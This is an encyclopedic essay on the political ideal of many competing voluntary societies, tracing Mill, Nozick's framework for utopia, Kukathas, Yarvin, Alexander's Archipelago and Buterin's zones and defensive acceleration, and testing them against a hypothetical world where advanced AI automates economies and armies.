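# Many competing societies as a political ideal for a world with advanced AI

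## What the ideal claims and the ideas it uses

A minority tradition in political philosophy holds that no single way of life suits everyone, and that the best world would contain many different societies for people to choose from. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but since 2025 it has found new readers among people who write about a world with advanced AI, meaning AI systems that can do most work, including research and military work, at least as well as skilled people. Some communities in such a world might hand nearly everything over to machines while others refused them, and supporters of the ideal want room for both.

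In this ideal, the world consists of many societies. A society is any self-governing group with its own rules and members, whether or not it holds territory. Adults join, stay and leave by choice, and societies compete for members by offering a better life, never by force. All societies must follow a few shared rules, chiefly a ban on attack and a right to leave. Each society decides everything else for itself, including how much AI it uses. The shared rules are the framework, and the guarantor is whatever body or arrangement enforces them.

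The ideal leaves almost entirely open how people should live. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it liberal pluralism and classes it as a "generator", a set of conditions from which good outcomes might come, rather than a destination. Supporters can think some societies are better than others, as long as they also think nobody has the standing to impose the best one on the rest.

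### What it is not

A tolerant state with many religions, subcultures and private schools also offers variety, but its legislature has final authority over them. A religious school in a liberal state teaches within limits that the legislature sets and may later tighten. Under the ideal, only the framework stands above the community that runs the school. The distinction is not sharp, though. In *Liberal Archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) pictures a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions instead of a hierarchy of authorities. Norton (2021), in a review of the book titled *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the liberal society is the sea, the associations are the islands, and members who will not follow an island's rules leave or face exclusion. A state that left its groups alone to that degree would come close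 to the ideal without breaking up.

The present world of sovereign states is plural too, but most people get their state at birth, most states restrict who may enter, and governments compete partly by threatening each other with armies. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) borrows Samuel Huntington's phrase "clash of civilisations" for a condition in which cultures compete for survival, sovereignty and supremacy, and places the ideal elsewhere on a map whose two axes are cultural integrity and permeability. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its way of life as newcomers arrive and children grow up. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. If cultures are strong and borders are closed, good and terrible societies persist side by side and nobody can move between them. If cultures are weak and borders are open, one culture can spread over all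 the others. If cultures are weak and borders are closed, Ramsahoye expects stagnation. The ideal needs strong cultures with borders that people can cross, which is a more demanding condition than "diversity" suggests, because the same openness that lets a member leave also lets outside influence in.

Competition among AI companies is separate from competition among societies. A customer who switches from one company's model to another's still lives under the same laws, among the same neighbours. And a thousand societies might all rent their AI systems from one firm, which would then have power over them that no treaty had granted. Companies also do not reliably produce variety. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) that the profit motive pushes large firms to please as many people as possible, and so towards sameness.

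### Where the idea comes from

John Stuart Mill argued in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), that while mankind remain imperfect there should be "different experiments of living", a phrase later writers keep returning to. He thought that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically", as long as nobody else was injured. Mill had individuals in mind. Extending his argument to communities that make rules for their members is a large step, because a community can treat its own dissenters in the way Mill did not want society to treat eccentrics. A year later the Belgian botanist and economist Paul Émile de Puydt proposed separating government from territory, so that neighbours could live under different governments without moving.

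The modern form dates from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that "utopia will consist of utopias, of many different and divergent communities" (quoted in Ramsahoye). Kukathas followed with his archipelago in 2003. The programmer Curtis Yarvin, under the pen name Mencius Moldbug, proposed an authoritarian version in *Patchwork* (2008), with thousands of tiny countries, each owned by a joint-stock company. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), imagined islands that like-minded people settle under their own charters, with a common government to keep the peace and guarantee that anyone can leave. Libertarians, monarchists and liberals have all proposed versions of the idea, and each can expect it to have room for the society they would have built anyway.

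Writers on advanced AI took up the idea again in 2025 and 2026. Buterin wants cultures to improve and compete without violence, and wants membership in them to no longer depend on birth. Ramsahoye says Nozick's vision has "arguably" become the closest thing to a consensus on what a good society after advanced AI would look like. The literature behind that judgement comes from the progress-studies, AI-alignment, rationalist and effective-altruist communities. These communities overlap and read each other's work, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other people want.

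### Exit and voice

Nearly every version of the ideal relies on the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 distinction between voice and exit. Members of an organisation that is failing them can use voice, by trying to change it from within, or exit, by leaving. The essayist Sarah Constantin gives voting, lobbying, filing a grievance and arguing in a meeting as examples of voice, and emigrating, quitting a job, buying from another firm and starting a rival club as examples of exit. Voice is slow and needs allies, and people who lose a vote are still bound by the result. Exit is quick and peaceful and needs nobody's agreement, which explains its appeal to people tired of politics.

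Leaving and complaining also affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. But if the most dissatisfied members leave, the society loses the people who would have pressed hardest for reform, and those who remain may be worse off.

Versions of the ideal differ in how much voice they give residents. Yarvin's is the extreme case, a design he describes as "all 'exit,' no 'voice'" in a passage that the anarchist writer Kevin Carson quotes. The company governs without regard to residents' opinions, and residents who dislike it can move. Carson replies that people without the capital to found a country of their own are free only to choose which lord will rule them. Alexander leaves the matter to each charter, which may set up an absolute monarchy or a direct democracy. The framework itself requires only exit, so a society with no elections could satisfy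 it.

An exit right here means a member's right to leave with somewhere to go. How useful it is depends on the exit cost, which is everything the person loses by leaving, such as property, family, work, standing or language. Constantin argues that leaving always involves some loss, because size brings advantages. Large organisations have returns to scale, cities have networks of people and trades, and a common language is more useful the more people speak it. Someone who secedes from an empire may end up free but poor and vulnerable. She adds that empires have often allowed a smaller sort of exit, in which subjects choose their own local customs but keep the empire's roads, law and army. Much of what the ideal promises resembles this smaller exit, with the framework in the empire's place. Constantin says leaving a big institution is easy when people don't need a big institution or when another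 will take them in. A world of many societies therefore has to contain some that are both attractive and willing to admit strangers.

Leaving a society by choice also assumes that people can choose for themselves. Survey & Range's *The Archipelago* (2026), a short essay that traces much the same history from Nozick to Alexander, says consent is critical to the model but also grossly complicates it, because persuasion, seduction and power all shape what people want before they decide anything.

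### Five reasons for it

Supporters give five main reasons for this ideal. The first is liberty, the principle that nobody, however wise, may impose a way of life on others. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* extends this to superintelligent AI systems that are confident they have found the correct values. Second, people differ, so a devout family and a commune of artists can each live better under rules that suit them than under a compromise that suits neither. Third, as Mill argued, people learn which arrangements work by trying them and comparing results. Fourth, having many societies protects against moral error, because if today's prevailing values turn out to be badly wrong, a world that has not imposed them everywhere still contains alternatives. Fifth, rulers whose subjects can leave have a reason to treat them decently.

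These reasons do not all support the same thing. Suppose that over a century everyone freely moves into societies of a single type. The survey's liberal pluralist would not object unless competitive pressure had in effect forced the choice, because the liberal pluralist values freedom from domination, not diversity for its own sake. Anyone who cares about experiment or insurance would see a serious loss even if the moves were free, because no other type of society would remain to compare with or fall back on. A guarantor would therefore have to know which reason it was serving before it could decide whether to keep unpopular societies alive. None of the five reasons will persuade someone who is sure of the right values and willing to spread them without consent. That person will see the ideal as putting freedom ahead of human flourishing.

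### Four societies, and what advanced AI does to them

A hypothetical world has four societies of one million people each. Society A has automated everything, including its farms, factories, laboratories and armed forces, and its people live on what the AI systems produce. Society B uses AI only in medicine. Society C is an AI-free society, meaning one that chooses to do without advanced AI, and its people do their own farming, teaching, nursing and governing. Society D is militarised, and its leaders want more land and subjects. The framework lets D keep its army and recruit willing members, but not take A, B or C by force.

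Advanced AI weakens the power that subjects have over rulers through their ability to leave. Exit restrains rulers only to the extent that they need the people who leave. If a tenth of C's population, 100,000 people, leaves, the society loses roughly a tenth of its workers, taxpayers and possible soldiers, and its rulers have every reason to ask what went wrong. If the same number leave A, output hardly changes because machines do the work, and the rulers may even be better off with fewer people to support. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Scott Alexander recalls that Yarvin, in his early writings, wanted weapons that fire only with the ruler's code, so that disloyal troops would be helpless, and counted on the free movement of people and capital as a separate safeguard against bad rule. An automated army would secure obedience to the ruler, but an automated economy would make free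 movement a much weaker safeguard.

Gaps between societies could also open within a few years. For illustration, if A and C started with equal economies and A's grew by 30 per cent a year while C's grew by 3 per cent, A would be about ten times as rich as C after ten years and about a hundred times as rich after twenty. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a dangerous period when AI capabilities are advancing, institutions for cooperation are unfinished and power is still unsettled. It warns that those with a head start could use it to lock in their advantage. Growth in every society would do little to reassure those that had fallen behind. Ramsahoye considers the extreme outcome, in which a single state wins the AI race, gains control of the whole world system and spreads its own beliefs everywhere.

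Dangerous capabilities may also become easier to acquire. Ramsahoye assumes that advanced AI makes it possible to design biological "superviruses". If such a project once needed a great power's laboratories but later needs only a small team with the right systems, even a small D, or a small faction inside B, could be a threat. Each additional self-governing society would then be another place where someone could prepare an attack without the others seeing it. All these effects depend on how closely real systems approach the definition of advanced AI. Where a society still needs people to run its economy and fight its wars, the older arguments about exit keep most of their strength.

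Writers who accept this much take four positions. Nozick and Alexander want many communities under one minimal authority. Buterin would do without a central authority and rely on defensive acceleration, or d/acc, his proposal to speed up technologies that protect people without central control. Others think that an authority strong enough to prevent catastrophe must come before any plurality. The extreme version of this view is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own rule. The philosopher William MacAskill treats plurality as part of viatopia, his term for an intermediate state of society that is well placed to reach a very good future without fixing what that future is.

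Five questions divide them, and each is easy to pose about the four societies:

- Can B and C stop an attack by D at a price they can afford? The answer turns on the offence-defence balance, how much it costs to attack successfully compared with what it costs to defend.
- Is a woman who grew up in C a voluntary member if leaving would cost her her family and her trade?
- If people drift from C to A, is A the better society, or only the richer and more tempting one?
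- Can C last at all beside neighbours that use advanced AI?
- If a guarantor is strong enough to hold back D, who holds back the guarantor?

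## Many communities under one minimal authority

Nozick gave the version with a guarantor its fullest defence in Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In the first two parts, he argues from individual rights to a minimal state, one that protects people against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing more. In Part III, he sets rights aside and starts from what people have hoped for in a utopia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls this the utopian route to the minimal state. The philosopher Ralf Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that this second route matters because readers who find Nozick's theory of rights unfounded, as critics often have, still need to answer it.

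### Why one design will not do

Nozick begins his argument by listing some three dozen very different people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Moses and Hugh Hefner. He asks the reader to describe the one society in which all of them would live best, including whether it would be rural or urban and whether it would have marriage, private property or one religion. He finds the idea of a single best answer incredible. A reader who believes in moral truth can agree with him, because he allows that each person may have an objectively best life. His argument needs only one of two claims to be true, either that those lives differ too much for one kind of community to serve them all, or that a wide range of lives tie for best for each person.

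Goods also conflict with one another. A community that shares everything equally gives up some of the rewards of independent ventures, and a community of adventurers gives up some safety. If nobody can have every good at once, each community must choose a mixture, and Nozick sees little reason to expect everyone to choose the same one.

Even if Nozick is wrong about this and one kind of society is best for everybody, someone still has to find out what it is like. He compares two methods. With a design device, people work out what the best society would be and then remake everything to match. With a filter device, they start with many candidates and throw out the ones that fail. He thinks people and their relationships are far too complicated for the first method, and invites the reader to picture cavemen meeting to settle the best society for all time. A filter needs less knowledge, since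 people can often recognize a failure without being able to describe success beforehand.

In the framework, members filter communities by trying them and then staying, changing them or leaving. A community that cannot keep its members struggles, splits or closes. Groups still use design at the start, when they draw up a plan and look for recruits. Nozick expects filtering and design to improve together, because as the surviving communities get better, members become harder to please and founders have better examples to work from. Records also let later generations retry ideas that failed under earlier conditions, whereas biological evolution cannot easily recover a lost mutation. He admits in a footnote that other filters are possible, so the merits of filtering in general do not prove that this filter is the right one. Members also leave because of what they dislike, which may not be what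 is bad for them.

Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), a sympathetic introduction, connects this part of the book with Nozick's account of justice, in which the justice of a distribution of property depends on how it came about, not on how much each person has. In both, he cares about the process and declines to specify the result. He would not guess what the communities would look like after 150 years.

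### The possible-worlds model

Utopia ought to be the best world for everyone in it, yet different people would choose different worlds. To give "best for everyone" a definite meaning, Nozick constructs a thought experiment:

1. You imagine a world and the people in it, and that world comes to exist with you inside.
2. Everyone in it has the same power. Anyone who would prefer another world can imagine that one and move there, and so can the people who live in it.
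3. People go on creating and leaving worlds until, perhaps, some world keeps its whole population.

He calls a world an association if all its inhabitants may leave in this way, and an "east-berlin" if some may not. An association is stable when no member can imagine another that he would rather belong to and believes would last.

A stable association cannot have an absolute monarch who lives off everyone else, because the others would imagine the same world without him and go there. Nor can it have a group of exploiters, of any size, that the others would be better off without. More generally, Nozick holds that a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all do better on their own. Game theorists define the core of a game in almost the same way, as the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by withdrawing with what it has.

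The condition also limits what a newcomer can get. Suppose ten people together produce 100 units a year and would produce 108 with an eleventh. They can pay her up to 8 and still have 100 for themselves. If she asks for 9, they would be left with 99, so they will turn her away.

They would prefer to offer less, say 5. But a second group of ten with the same prospects could then offer 6 and still gain 2, and a third could offer 7. Because anyone can imagine yet another group, the groups cannot collude to keep the offers low, and the offers rise to 8. She therefore receives her marginal contribution, the difference her presence makes to the total. Nozick recognises this as the economists' model of a competitive market, with communities in place of employers. The economist Charles Tiebout had described households choosing among towns in a similar way.

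The same reasoning applies to existing members, since deciding whether to stay with someone amounts to deciding whether to admit him. Suppose one of the original ten takes 30 of the 100, leaving 70 for the other nine. If those nine could produce 92 without him, they will leave. He can keep at most 8, the difference between what the group produces with him and without him.

Nozick acknowledges that his argument is intuitive and that he offers no formal proof. Extending the example shows what a proof would have to address. If the eleven people are interchangeable, each adds 8, so the rule assigns 88 units in total and leaves 20 unassigned. The gap closes if people can regroup into communities of the most productive size, where one more person adds exactly the average. But there may be no such size, and Nozick does not show that stable associations exist. He mentions a community whose total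 benefit is the square of its membership. Ten members would then share 100 and eleven would share 121, so everyone would always gain by moving to a larger community, and no community would ever settle.

His definition of stability is also circular, because a member compares his association only with others that he believes would be stable. Bader considers the circularity harmless, but it has the odd result that a miserable association can count as stable if its members are convinced that every better one would be unstable.

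Relations between people in the model are less mercenary than the arithmetic suggests. A person can gain much more from a community than the others give up, since they may lose nothing by being good company. The members of an association can also divide things by some other principle, such as equal shares, if they all accept it. Agreement has to be unanimous because a dissenter would leave for a world of people who think as he does. Unanimity doesn't make a principle decent, and Nozick concedes that some worlds could adopt atrocious ones.

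He adds one restriction that the model depends on. Nobody may imagine people designed to want, above all else, to live in the imaginer's world and do what he tells them. Such people would be slaves who never left, and no rival world could attract them. The restriction also rules out giving them a past that the imaginer knows will produce that wish. A real government that reliably shaped what its subjects want would be doing what this rule forbids.

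Advanced AI undermines societies' bidding for members. Society A doesn't need more workers, so its members would lose by offering a newcomer from C anything. She would have to rely on A's generosity, on a rule of equal shares that everyone in A accepts, or on people there enjoying her company. The model allows for all of these, but competition for her presence was supposed to ensure that she could count on decent terms.

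### From imagined worlds to real communities

The real counterpart of the model is the framework, and Nozick lists four ways in which the two differ:

- Nobody can create companions at will, so a person may want a kind of community that too few others want.
- Communities affect one another. They need self-defence, foreign relations and some way to settle disputes, whereas in the model the only thing one association can do to another is attract its members.
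- It costs something to find out about other communities and something more to move.
- Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they do not leave.

All four differences appear among the societies A to D. C may end up with too few people to staff its own hospitals. D has an army on its neighbours' borders. A farmer in C may have no reliable information about daily life in A and no money to move there, and D's leaders have a strong reason to keep their conscripts uninformed.

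Bader shows that the differences between the model and the real world weaken the argument. In the model, everyone stays put only when nobody can think of anything better. In the real world, people may also stay because moving is too expensive or because someone would stop them. A community's stability is therefore evidence that its members think it the best available only when leaving is free and nobody is coerced.

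Nozick partly anticipates this. He warns that a society meeting most of the model's conditions might be worse than one that departs widely from it, if the unmet conditions undermine the effects of the others. His claim for the framework is fairly modest. He argues that more people can live close to the way they wish with a range of communities than with only one kind. That claim does not depend on stability and holds even if Bader is right, though it falls well short of promising the best of all possible worlds.

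### Illiberal communities and three kinds of utopian

The framework is libertarian, but the communities within it need not be. They may restrict books, regulate sexual conduct or hold all property in common, provided that members have agreed to join. In Nozick's example, a kibbutz can require equal sharing and refuse to let any member opt out without leaving. He denies nations the same power, partly because people in a face-to-face community cannot avoid being confronted with each other's nonconformity, and partly because such a community can own its land jointly and so set the rules for using it.

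Societies as large as A to D do not fit easily on either side of that line. C has a million people, most of whom will never meet. If C counts as a nation, then on Nozick's principles its government may not forbid a farmer to run an AI system on his own land, and he would have a right to stay and ignore the ban. C could avoid the problem by holding all its land in common, or by getting every adult to sign a contract accepting the ban. Both are possible, but they are much stricter arrangements than a country that has voted to do without advanced AI. Whether the framework has room for an AI-free society like C depends on which kind of arrangement C has.

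Communities also change after people have joined them. Nozick acknowledges that it is fairer to tell a stranger not to join than to tell an established member to leave. He suggests that people joining a community sign a contract that requires it to compensate them if it departs from an agreed structure. People joining B could ask for a contract that compensates them if the majority later brings AI into the schools.

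He then sorts utopians by how they would treat people who disagree with them. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into a single pattern. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone but will force nobody. Existential utopians want only for their own pattern to exist somewhere and be able to last. An existential utopian in C can support the framework wholeheartedly. A missionary in A who is sure the world will eventually accept automation can support it too, although she will not much value the variety it protects in the meantime.

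D's leaders cannot support the framework, because they plan to take people who have not agreed to come. No framework could satisfy them and also leave B free to refuse, so a framework that protects choice has to exclude them. By contrast, outsiders can refuse anything that missionaries or existential utopians ask of them.

Nozick thinks almost every other utopian will accept the framework at some point, since each expects good and rational people to choose his pattern freely. The words "at some point" concede a lot, because a utopian who thinks people today are too corrupt to choose well could promise them the framework after two generations of compulsory education. Nozick replies that the proponents of such a scheme are obviously fallible themselves, and that few people would give them the necessary powers. He also believes, with Tocqueville, that people learn to use freedom well only by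 having it. His point about powers assumes that the reformers need permission, which they might not if they had an automated army. Bader examines the appeal to common ground, along with the arguments that the minimal state realises the model and is the best means to utopia, and judges that none of them establishes what Nozick wanted.

### What UniGov has to do

Nozick gives his central authority three jobs: preventing invasions, settling disputes that communities cannot settle peacefully, and enforcing the right to leave. He declines to say what form it should take. Alexander's essay on the Archipelago, reposted at Slate Star Codex Abridged, supplies much of the detail he left out.

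Alexander sees a problem with the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Read strictly, the rule covers little beyond violence and theft. It doesn't cover tobacco advertising, which injures nobody directly but leads more people to smoke. If harm also includes whatever someone thinks weakens the fabric of society, every group can use the rule against every other, with one demanding a ban on gay marriage and another a ban on religious schools. Alexander proposes letting people sort themselves into communities that each decide what counts as harm. Survey & Range describes the result as liberalism extended from the government of individuals to the government of nations.

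The communities need a united government, or UniGov, to keep them apart. Its first duty is to stop war. Every community contributes to a common military whose only task is to defeat invaders. This greatly benefits B and C, which can share the expense of holding off D instead of each matching its army. But the common force would also have to be stronger than A's, even if A has never threatened anybody, because A's automated forces may be the best in the world. If A also supplies most of the common force's machines, the other communities will want to know whose orders those machines follow.

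UniGov also deals with harms that cross borders. Alexander's example is carbon emissions that endanger other communities. UniGov orders the polluter to stop and, if the polluter refuses, sends in the military. Emissions from the power stations that supply A's factories could easily count as such a harm.

UniGov must also prevent unwanted outside influence, which he calls memetic contamination. No community may broadcast material into another that has chosen to avoid it, and nobody may bring televisions to people who want to live without them. Each community decides how much contact it has with the others. C could therefore refuse A's machine-made films and AI companions, and UniGov would have to make A comply.

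Alexander ranks protecting exit, especially for the young, as UniGov's highest duty. Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket, and if a community obstructs them, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". UniGov also regulates how communities raise children and sends a teacher to tell every child what other communities exist. C therefore cannot fully control outside influence, since its children will learn about A even if their parents object. UniGov's capital admits anyone who wants to live there. Nozick's framework has no equivalent, and open admission would matter a great deal to people whose labour no automated society needs.

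Finally, UniGov discourages people from using a community's benefits and leaving before they have paid for them. Parents might move to a society with high taxes and excellent schools, then go home once their children had grown up. Alexander imagines that UniGov would charge such people a higher tax. He suggests that UniGov might keep the money rather than give it to the community they left, because it would be wrong to make a lesbian who had fled a Christian community pay for its upkeep. A nurse who trained at C's expense and then moved to B could expect to pay this higher tax.

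In a separate passage about racial separatism, Alexander adds redistributive taxes from richer communities to poorer ones. Nozick explicitly forbids a nation to compel such transfers. This disagreement would be minor if the islands were roughly equal in wealth. But if A were a hundred times as rich as C, whether to compel transfers would probably be the largest question the central government faced, and C's survival might depend on the answer.

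Alexander does not present this as a plan. There is no empty archipelago to settle, and he observes that few Americans move for political reasons even between states, where moving is easy. He recommends becoming a little more like the Archipelago where possible, mainly by letting people form subcultures, many of them online, whose norms they choose. Meaningness' *Archipelago politics*, an unfinished web page, also says the Archipelago would have been the natural political expression of a world of subcultures, but concludes that neither can work.

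### Kukathas and Yarvin

Kukathas would take several of these duties away from the central authority. *The liberal archipelago* makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton contrasts this view with those of other recent liberals, who tend to favour special rights for minority groups but insist that the groups respect their members' liberal rights. Kukathas would give groups no special rights and would let them treat their members illiberally, so long as the members can leave.

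Kukathas wants no authority to enforce a common standard of justice, and UniGov would enforce one through its child-rearing laws and compulsory class. Under his scheme, C could bring up its children knowing next to nothing about A, which Alexander would not allow. Nozick is closer to Alexander here, since he says that children must somehow learn what alternatives the world offers, though he admits that their home community may object. In Kukathas's favour, people who disagree about how to live usually disagree about justice too, and a common standard is likely to be that of whichever party has the most power in the central authority. But the lack of a common standard harms members who would have wanted to leave and never found out that they could.

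Yarvin keeps the many jurisdictions but removes the vote. Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader* prints his proposal directly after Alexander's essay, and the two schemes are superficially similar, but they restrain rulers differently. If one of Alexander's island monarchs tries to detain a resident, the resident can appeal to UniGov. In Yarvin's Patchwork, only the wish to keep residents' business restrains the company that owns the country.

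In Nozick's arithmetic, a company competing for residents will give up as much as 8 to keep someone who adds 8 to its revenue. It will give nothing to a resident who adds nothing, and she has no vote she could use to get more. Even a productive resident is protected only while she can leave. A company with its own army might find it cheaper to stop her leaving than to outbid its rivals, and she has no remedy unless some outside body enforces her right to leave.

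### The politics inside UniGov

*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, published on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Alexander's essay but calls his blog probably one of the best on the internet. One serious complaint against the essay is that it assumes away politics. The islands live in peace because UniGov has already settled everything they would have fought over, and the essay never explains how.

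Alexander distinguishes between strict and loose harm. Suppose A offers young people in C free passage, a generous income and an AI companion that has studied what each of them likes. In the strict sense A has done no harm, because it has only made an offer, as societies competing for members are supposed to do. In the loose sense it is harming C by breaking up families and taking away the workers on whom the old depend. UniGov has to choose which sense to apply, and its choice will favour A or C. A similar problem arises when UniGov's teacher gives C's children what Alexander calls a basic non-brainwashed view of the world, because A and C will not agree on what that view contains. Alexander wanted to avoid endless arguments about indirect harm, but UniGov, which has an army, would still have to settle them. He does not say who chooses its officials or how it decides disputed cases.

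The best reply is that the scheme was meant only to leave fewer decisions to politics. Nozick says he does not expect politics to wither away, and he lists disputes he cannot resolve, such as what people who leave owe for their education and whether a community may hold someone it wants to punish. In an ordinary state, one legislature decides about marriage, schools, property and religion for everybody, and those who lose the vote live under the result. Under the framework, most of those decisions stay with the communities. Someone who loses a central vote on carbon emissions still lives in a community she chose. Nozick also suggests that different regions might try slightly different frameworks and learn from each other, so that people could apply the filter to the guarantor's rules as well.

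The strength of this reply depends on how much the central authority would still have to do. Alexander's examples are mostly about sexual morals, the casting of films and free doughnuts at work, and nearly all of that can be left to each island, but the control of dangerous technology cannot. If a small team in D could design a pathogen, B and C would be foolish to wait for an invasion before calling on the guarantor. UniGov would have to know what laboratories were doing in D and, in fairness, in A and B too. It would need a list of forbidden research and the power to enforce it on societies that had voted against it. Nozick left the question of how to control his central authority to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances, but he was writing about an authority that stops armies at the border. An inspectorate working inside every society would be much harder to control,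 even if it still did nothing except prevent attacks.

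## Many societies without a central authority, protected by defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin would rather reduce what a guarantor has to do than find someone fit for the role. If B and C can easily protect themselves, nobody has to inspect every laboratory in D or keep an army that could defeat A's. He thinks the right technology can make this possible, and that advanced AI makes it urgent because AI would make a bad central authority much harder to escape.

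In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin cites a Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even a despot with a large empire had to delegate to local agents and could not watch everyone, so his opponents could usually regroup somewhere. Modern transport made distant places easier to control, and Buterin expects AI to make it easier to watch everyone by collecting and interpreting information about a whole population. Robot soldiers would also never refuse a ruler's orders. A world government with these tools could become despotic and stay that way, whereas if the world is divided into many societies, others still exist when one becomes despotic.

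He argues in a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), that central authorities are often the source of the danger. His main examples come from Covid. He says that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. The origin of the virus remains disputed, and in the second example the central body was slow rather than malicious. But a slow guarantor would still be harmful if every society had to wait for it to act.

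Buterin also doubts that people would accept such an authority. For *My techno-optimism*, he ran nine small polls on three online platforms. Each asked whether people would prefer a single body (a company, a government or a multinational organisation) to have highly advanced AI ten years before anyone else, or a ten-year delay for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The respondents are not representative of humanity, but they are the sort of people who might otherwise have favoured developing AI without delay.

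### Tribes, zones and a fair contest

In *Let a thousand societies bloom*, Buterin proposes that new societies be created by tribes, which innovate in culture, and zones, which innovate in rules. A tribe is a community that people join by choice, often with members in many countries, and it stands between the individual and the giant state or company. Churches, clubs and local governments used to fill that gap, but they are mostly local, while the communities that matter most to people are increasingly continental or global.

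Culture here means everything from food and music to how people learn, do business and settle quarrels. Buterin thinks reformers tend to make one of three mistakes about it. Some impose a culture from above, which gives anyone convinced of their culture's merits an excuse to dominate others. Some want to preserve every culture as it is, even though cultures exist to serve their members and all of them could do that better. Others leave everything to individual choice and end up with the same soft drink and glass towers everywhere.

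Relying on individual choice is a particular problem for people who want an AI-free society. Buterin points out that clean air, working habits and limits on technology depend on a whole environment, which no individual can create alone. A farmer who wants to live without AI will struggle to do so in a town where the school, the clinic and the bank all rely on it. A world without a central authority can offer him that life only if many other people have chosen it too.

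Buterin therefore wants a contest that is free of violence and is not decided only by short-term appeal, such as how fast a post spreads or how pleasant something is at the moment. A good culture should have room to show its long-term benefits. He borrows an example from the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who popularised the network state, a community that forms online, acquires property in many places and eventually seeks diplomatic recognition. In Srinivasan's "Keto Kosher" society, members buy apartment buildings and gyms together and ban processed food and sugar at the border. Sugar has immediate appeal, but the case for the society rests on its members' health after some years, which could be compared with the health of rival groups trying other diets.

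But somebody has to keep the contest fair. If A's entertainment draws young people out of C because it is more fun in the short term, A has won in the way Buterin dislikes. Alexander would have UniGov intervene. Buterin's proposal has no such body, so C would have to make its long-term advantages visible enough to keep its young people, or restrict what reaches them.

Zones are territories where a host country permits different laws. Buterin expects most new jurisdictions to be zones, because countries very rarely give up sovereignty and a fully independent new country needs either its neighbours' approval or an army. Host countries can benefit from zones. Bhutan is building Gelephu Mindfulness City near its border with India, hoping to attract foreign business without exposing the whole country's culture to it. Próspera, a zone in Honduras, pays 12 per cent of its tax revenue to the Honduran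 government.

Próspera is also trying an alternative to regulation that some economists, including Robin Hanson, support. Residents may do what they like if an insurer agrees to pay for any harm they cause. Competition should produce sensible rules without a legislature, because insurers lose customers if they are too strict and pay for disasters if they are too lax. So far the zone itself runs the only insurer, so Próspera has not yet tested whether competition produces such rules.

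Buterin's best argument for such projects is that they limit how many people a bad idea affects. Radicals who found a zone have to attract residents and soon learn whether their idea works, instead of trying it on a whole country by taking over its government. He has the impression, based only on the people he meets, that those who start building tribes and zones lose interest in taking over countries.

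Every zone is still under a state that protects it and could close it. Buterin thinks countries should not be able to abolish a zone whenever the political mood changes, but he doesn't say who would stop them. In the near term, his plan relies on existing states as guarantors, with no guarantor above them.

### What happened at Zuzalu

Buterin tried a small version himself in 2023, when he brought about 200 people to Montenegro for two months in an experiment called Zuzalu. They came from communities interested in Ethereum, longevity, rationalism and AI. He reports in *Let a thousand societies bloom* that 200 people were enough for subcultures to form, with some running and taking cold plunges while others cooked hotpot or held salons. He considers two months a much better trial for a new city than a week, because people treat a week away as a break but come to treat a two-month stay as their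 normal life.

Similar gatherings followed, which he calls popups. One of the organisers, Edge City, reportedly now brings in more cash than it spends. But popups are expensive, because short rentals cost more than long ones. A group that stays for 40 days can decorate its buildings with little better than paper and cardboard. It is also hard to involve local people seriously, because in a country of a few million, very few residents will share a niche interest.

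Buterin's most important finding is that the movement tended to drop new forms of governance and the search for legal autonomy, which had both been central to its early ideology. He finds this understandable. Founders can run a popup as they please because anyone who objects can start another one, as happened when Vitalia, a longevity community, split in two. And 30 days is too short for a new legal system to be of much use.

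People could leave Zuzalu so easily that nobody needed what Hirschman calls voice, or trying to change a place from within. C lacks the conditions that made leaving easy. People at a popup have homes elsewhere, and they have not put their savings into the place or buried their parents there. Dissatisfied farmers in C cannot copy their valley and move to the copy. Zuzalu therefore gives some evidence that strangers with shared interests can quickly form a community, but almost none about how such a community would govern or defend itself over a generation.

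Over time, popups also became shorter, smaller and more generic, and Buterin came to worry that they would end up as a few more conferences. He now recommends permanent sites, but fears that these will turn into glorified coworking spaces. A site does not have to be large. Longyearbyen has 2,600 people and supports a hospital, a school, an airport and about ten restaurants, though it belongs to Norway and does not have to defend itself. Próspera, with about 100 people, had one restaurant within walking distance of where Buterin stayed. He does not expect most people to live in tribes or zones. He predicts only a somewhat more dynamic world with more options, and notes that new cultures lack the profit motive that has made startups so easy to copy.

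### Defence that needs no protector

Larger and more independent societies would need protection, which defensive acceleration is meant to provide. In *d/acc*, Buterin argues that its two aims, easier defence and less central control, belong together because decentralised and democratic government does best where defence is easy. He expects places where defence is hard to go through a period of war and then be ruled by the strongest, or by someone who offers protection and never gives up power.

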